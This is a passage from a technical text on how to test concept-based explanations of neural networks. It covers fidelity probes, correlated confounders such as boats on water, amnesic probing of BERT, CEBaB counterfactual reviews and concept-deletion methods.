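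Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, network, concept method and prompt with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, which cost about seven dollars. Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, so they ranked the methods within each combination of settings and counted each ranking as a vote. Non-negative factorisation, the technique behind ICE, ranked best overall.

Singular value decomposition did better on several standard metrics, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the network's decisions. It chooses the directions that reconstruct the activations with the smallest squared error, which gives it an advantage on any metric that measures how well the layer is preserved but doesn't make the directions easy to describe. Zhang and colleagues' image experiments had shown a similar difference between principal component analysis and the non-negative method.

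*ConSim* illustrates the problem for readers with concepts from a network that assigns occupations to short biographies. One concept's strongest words include "surgery", "operation" and "scalpel", which a reader can easily connect with "surgeon". Another's are "globalization", "appellate", "less", "examines" and "journalism". A reader could only guess what this second concept stands for, but an SVM could still make good use of it if its scores happened to differ between occupations.

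*ConSim* used language models as readers. They may not use explanations as people do, although Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which studies with language models and studies with people tended to reach similar conclusions. A language model could also use prior knowledge of what surgeons do to predict an accurate network's output from the biography alone, so the experiments include baseline prompts for comparison. Random directions would make a useful extra baseline. If readers given the strongest words for random directions predict the network's output as well as readers given the real concepts, the concepts aren't helping them, even if a classifier trained on the same scores has high fidelity.

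## High scores from concepts the model does not use

A concept can have the right name and an accurate detector, predict the model's output far better than a random direction, and still play no part in the model's decisions. This happens when the concept usually occurs together with what the model actually uses, as with the model that sorted cats and dogs by colour.

### A network that depends only on the background

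Suppose a network sorts photographs into "boat" and "car". It outputs "boat" when the background is water and "car" when the background is road, and nothing else in the picture affects its output. Object and background match in 95 per cent of the 1,000 test photographs.

| | Water | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 475 | 25 |
| Car | 25 | 475 |

An analyst fits a tree whose only input is a perfectly accurate "boat" score. The tree predicts "boat" for boats and "car" for cars, so it agrees with the network on 475 + 475 = 950 photographs, or 95 per cent. Correcting for class shares doesn't help much, because the two outputs are equally common and the score relative to the majority guess is still 0.90.

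The analyst then collects another 1,000 photographs, with 250 of each combination. The same tree now matches the network's output on 500 of them, which is no better than chance. If the analyst edits the photographs to swap boats and cars but keeps the backgrounds, the network's output never changes, whereas replacing the background always changes it.

Checking whether the tree repeats the network's mistakes would also reveal the problem, if the true label is the object. The network is then wrong on the 50 mismatched photographs, and the tree repeats none of those mistakes. But if the task was to tell water from road, the network makes no mistakes. The tree still scores 95 per cent, and the analyst has no network errors to check it against.

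Adding "water" to the list of concepts solves the problem if its detector is good. The tree then splits on "water" and agrees with the network on every photograph. If the detector is right only 90 per cent of the time, with random errors, splitting on "water" gives 90 per cent agreement and splitting on "boat" gives 95. CART therefore starts with "boat", which the network does not use, because it is easier to detect. A second split on "water" changes no prediction. Among the 500 boats, the detector reports a road for about 70, but about 48 of those are really on water, so "boat" remains the best guess.

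### From agreement to use

The reasoning that leads from a high score to a claim about the network goes roughly like this:

1. A simple classifier that receives only the concept scores agrees with the network on 95 per cent of held-out inputs.
2. The scores therefore contain enough information to predict the network's output on most inputs of this kind.
3. A concept that the network didn't use could not predict its output this well.
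4. The network therefore uses the concept.

Step 1 is a measurement, and step 2 follows from it, apart from sampling error. The argument fails at step 3. The boat network never uses the object, but the object still predicts the network's output very well because boats are usually on water.

The argument would be valid if, in the test data, the concept were statistically independent of everything else that affects the output. The output of a network that ignored the concept would then be independent of it too, and no classifier could use the concept to predict the output better than by always guessing the most common class. Any real improvement on that guess would show that the output depends on the concept. But ordinary photographs rarely meet this condition, and an analyst seldom knows everything else that affects the output.

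A more modest check compares fidelity with how often the concept and its rival coincide. If the network used only the background, a tree given only the object concept could match its decisions on at most 95 per cent of these photographs. A fidelity of 99 per cent would therefore show that the network does not rely on the background alone, but the network could still be using another feature that coincides with boats even more often.

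Some models are trained to make their concept-based predictions agree with the network's own. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) gives an image network an extra branch, which computes concept scores and predicts the class from them. During training, a penalty called the fidelity loss pushes this prediction towards the network's own. The reported class comes from the original network alone, which was right 91.68 per cent of the time on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Setting all ten concept scores to zero would not change that class, because the scores don't feed into the output. The branch may still use the same features as the network, because both start from the same activations, but their agreement can't show that it does.

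### Decodable properties that don't affect the output

The experiment that Belinkov describes, in which a linguistic property never varied in the training data, is good evidence that networks can keep information they don't need. Step 3 may seem plausible to someone who expects training to discard such information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To hold verb tense constant, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of ordinary pairs.

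A probe recovered tense from the activations of one recurrent network with 82.8 per cent accuracy when the network was trained only on the past tense, and 82.9 per cent when it was trained on ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Much of the tense information came from the network's pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on a network of this type trained on the full data fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Even then, networks trained only on the past tense encoded tense about as well as those trained on ordinary pairs.

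Another experiment used an artificial task in which the answer was "yes" if two strings of letters began with the same letter. The letter "c" was inserted at random into half the strings and had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

These were ordinary probes, and a decodable property doesn't automatically raise fidelity. If every test sentence is in the past tense, a correct "tense" score doesn't help a tree predict the model's output. But a property that varies with the output can raise fidelity even if the model doesn't use it. In another version of the letter task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted "c" into both strings whenever the answer was "yes". A network could then solve the task by comparing first letters or by looking for "c". A tree that received only "contains c" would agree almost perfectly with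 any accurate network, whichever rule the network had learned.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses a property by removing that property from its activations. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their procedure trains a linear SVM to predict the property from the activations, removes the directions the SVM relies on, and trains another SVM on what is left. This repeats until the SVM's accuracy is within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common value. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions from the original activations.

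| Property removed | Probe accuracy (majority guess) | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

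The probe identified phrase starts far more accurately than chance, yet removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in BERT's accuracy (0.085), but six cases are too few to estimate a correlation well.

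BERT may still use phrase boundaries in other settings. In this experiment, the input included the word to be predicted. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while random removal lowered it only to 57.5. Removing phrase starts from some middle layers also hurt performance more than random removal did. A finding that a network doesn't use a concept therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

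### Four complete concepts and the wrong effects

A set of concepts can be nearly complete even when a method gets the effect of each one wrong. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) could measure such errors because they had pairs of texts that differed in only one concept. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that the food, service, ambience or noise became good, bad or unmentioned, without changing anything else. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people rated each text from one to five stars.

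The researchers trained four kinds of language model to predict the ratings, and the four concepts had a completeness above 0.9 for each kind. The models also clearly responded to the concepts. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change to noise raised it by 0.75. The experiment therefore tests whether high completeness comes with a correct account of what each concept does, rather than whether unused concepts can score highly.

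For each pair of texts, Abraham and colleagues compared the true change in the model's output probabilities with the change that an explanation method predicted. Cosine distance compares the directions of the two changes. It is 0 if the directions are the same, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. Euclidean distance also takes the size of the changes into account. These are the results for BERT with five star ratings.

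| Method | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Average difference between groups | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Output on a similar real review | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Iterative removal with linear SVMs | 0.59 | 0.80 |

TCAV and ConceptSHAP did no better than random at predicting the direction of the change. The similar-review baseline finds another real review with the desired qualities and takes the difference between the model's two outputs, without using any explanation of the model. Only iterative removal, the procedure from *Amnesic Probing*, beat this baseline on cosine distance, and only slightly.

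S-Learner is in effect a fidelity probe. It fits a logistic regression to the model's output using labels for the four concepts, then changes one label and measures how the regression's prediction changes. It had the lowest Euclidean distance in the table. Evidently, a simple probe can estimate effects fairly well when the model uses the concepts and the list covers most of what matters. S-Learner also had an advantage over TCAV and ConceptSHAP because, unlike them, it received the direction of the edit.

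The comparison also disadvantaged TCAV because Abraham and colleagues fitted each direction to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't. Praise for the food and complaints about it both counted as "food", so a step along that direction has no obvious effect on the rating. They built ConceptSHAP's directions in a similar way, which makes the completeness figure suspicious. A mention of the food is weak evidence of whether the writer liked it, yet four scores of this kind let a fitted network recover over 90 per cent of the model's accuracy above chance. The scores almost certainly leaked information about praise and complaint too.

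Edits that changed bad service to good raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars but BERT's by 1.42. A probe fitted to the true ratings would not detect this difference.

### Changing the input or deleting the concept

The edited reviews are counterfactual inputs, which are versions of an input in which only one concept differs. If the output changes, the model depends on the concept or on something else the edit changed. Such inputs take work to make and never isolate the concept perfectly. In 99 per cent of cases, at least three out of five people agreed that an edit had achieved its goal. But when two people edited the same review towards the same goal, the resulting ratings sometimes differed, usually by no more than one star. An edited photograph may also have altered shadows or visible seams, and a network could respond to those. A null result is less ambiguous. If replacing the boat never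 changes the output in 1,000 photographs, the network almost certainly doesn't depend on the boat for photographs of that kind.

An analyst can also leave the input alone and delete the concept from the activations. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define deletion as the smallest change to the activations that brings the concept's score to zero. For activations h and a concept direction v, the result is

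h′ = h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v.

If a picture has activations (2, 1) and the "striped" direction is (0.6, 0.8), the picture's score for "striped" is 2.0. Subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activations leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. The analyst passes these new activations through the model's remaining layers and compares the output with the original output.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) find concepts by non-negative factorisation, rank them by importance and then delete them. To measure importance, they multiply each concept's score by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, run the remaining layers and record how much the output varies. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index, the share of this variance that would remain on average if the multipliers of all the other concepts were fixed.

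For example, suppose a class's logit is 3u₁ + u₂ and both concept scores are 1. The random multipliers give the first term nine times the variance of the second, so the concepts' importances are 0.9 and 0.1. A deletion curve plots the logit as concepts are removed in order of importance. It falls from 4 to 1 to 0 in this order, but from 4 to 3 to 0 in the opposite order. The steeper early drop shows that the first ranking is better. An insertion curve plots the logit as concepts are added back, and should rise quickly.

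Ranking concepts by Sobol index gave steeper deletion and insertion curves than ranking them by TCAV on more than 100,000 images. This is useful evidence, but the test favours the Sobol index, which is also computed by shrinking concept scores and measuring how the output changes.

Deletion can make an unused concept look important if the direction fitted for it partly captures a concept the model does use. Suppose the boat network's layer has one activation for the background (1 for water, −1 for road) and another for the object (1 for a boat, −1 for a car), and the output depends only on the background. An analyst finds a "boat" direction by subtracting the mean for cars from the mean for boats in the original photographs. Because 95 per cent of boats are on water, the direction is proportional to (0.9, 1), when it should be (0, 1). Deleting it from a boat on water, with activations (1,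 1), leaves about (0.06, −0.05). The background activation falls by about 94 per cent, so the analyst would conclude that the network relies heavily on boats. Deleting the direction (0, 1) instead leaves (1, 0), and the output stays the same.

Fitting the direction to the balanced photographs, with 250 of each combination, gives exactly (0, 1). An SVM could also find this direction from the original set, because the object activation alone separates boats from cars in this example. With noisier activations, the SVM would probably use the background too.

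### The dispute over deletion

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable to use even as a benchmark. One objection is that it is unclear how to delete a concept. Setting its score to zero may leave traces of it behind or damage other concepts. Elazar and colleagues found that traces do remain. After they removed parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. They had used SVMs to remove all the linear information they could find, but the later layers could apparently rebuild the property from what was left. A deletion may therefore have no effect because it is incomplete.

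The other objection is that deletion may produce activations unlike any the network has processed, and its behaviour on them is unpredictable. In the striped picture example, if the layer uses ReLU, no activation can be negative, so (0.8, −0.6) could never come from a real input. Kumar and Ahuja also cite an attack on explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs. The attackers changed a model's behaviour on such inputs to hide its dependence on an undesirable feature in real ones.

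Several replies meet these objections in part:

- **Random directions.** If removing as many random directions does little harm, the number of directions removed can't explain the damage. But activations usually vary less along random directions than along ones chosen by a classifier, so the control may disturb the layer less.
- **Restoring the property.** Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct part of speech after deleting it and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy went from 61.9 to 97.3 per cent, which suggests that the deletion had removed little else that mattered. With grammatical relations it reached only 73.8, so that deletion had removed other things too. Retraining can also adapt the layer to unusual activations, so this check says little about the objection that they are out of range.
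- **Small changes.** The deletion that Li and colleagues define moves the activations no further than necessary. In their tests of whether evaluation measures give consistent results, they rejected four measures, none of which used deletion. A consistent measure can still be consistently wrong, and the smallest change can still leave the normal range, as it did for the striped picture.
- **Non-negative concepts.** In the method of Fel and colleagues, every part of the rebuilt activations is zero or positive, so deletion can't create negative values. It can still create combinations that no photograph would produce.

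Averaging over realistic replacement values would be more accurate than using zero, but Kumar and Ahuja point out that it takes a lot of computation. Zabounidis and colleagues' test applies the same idea with less computation by swapping in another input's concept scores. These scores are real, but their combination with the rest of the activations may not be realistic. Counterfactual inputs written by people largely avoid both unrealistic values and unrealistic combinations, because the network processes an ordinary text from the start.

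These objections are good reasons not to read a single deletion score as an exact measure of faithfulness. But without interventions, only measures of agreement remain, and those can't distinguish between concepts that always occur together in the data. If "boat" and "water" had the same score on every test photograph, any measure of agreement, including SURF, would give them equal ratings. A reasonable compromise is to delete the concept in more than one way, include the controls, and check the result against a small set of edited inputs.

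### What decorrelated test data adds

In a decorrelated test set, such as the balanced boat photographs, the concept and its suspected rival vary independently. An analyst with such a set can keep using a tree or an SVM without changing the network's activations. Sometimes the ordinary test set already contains enough mismatched cases, and the analyst needs only background labels to report agreement on them separately. The object tree agreed with the network on none of the 50 mismatched photographs. It would have agreed on all 50 if the network had used only the object.

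Testing the old tree on balanced data shows whether its rule still describes the network when the correlation is gone, while fitting a new tree on that data can reveal a better rule. With the "water" detector that is right 90 per cent of the time, CART now chooses "water", which gives 90 per cent agreement, over "boat", which gives 50 per cent. On the original photographs, "boat" scored higher.

Suppose another network outputs "boat" only if there is a boat and the background is water. A tree given only the object concept matches its output on 97.5 per cent of the original photographs and 75 per cent of the balanced ones. The drop to an intermediate score shows that the object is only part of the rule. A tree of depth 2 given both concepts would reach 100 per cent.

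If every boat is on water and every car is on a road, the two kinds of probe mislead in different ways. A tree splits on whichever concept has the slightly better detector and ignores the other. A linear SVM gives the two concepts the same weight if their scores are equally accurate and equally scaled. If the network uses only the background, a reader might wrongly conclude from the tree that only the object matters, and from the SVM that both matter equally. Even a few mismatched inputs in the training data, such as boats on roads, can let both probes find the right concept if its detector is accurate enough.

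Balancing the data doesn't help if the concept's detector responds to the rival concept instead. Suppose the "boat" detector responds to water. A tree that uses it will give the same answer as the background-only network on every photograph in the balanced set, and the analyst will conclude that the network uses boats. Comparing the detector's output with human labels on the mismatched photographs would expose the error.

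Balancing also controls only for the rival features that the analyst thought of. If boats in the collection tend to be white and cars dark, a network that uses colour will still look as if it uses the object. An analyst can balance a few such features, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes/no feature, and some combinations are rare. Rare combinations can also introduce other differences. For example, boats on roads are usually on trailers. For a concept that nearly restates the output, such as "non-critical victim in view" in the Minecraft study, natural examples in which the two differ may be too scarce for balancing.

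Good agreement on balanced data can show that the network's output depends on the object, but not that information about the object passes through the layer the analyst studied. To find out whether the concept activations in that layer affect the output, the analyst still has to change them and see whether the output changes.
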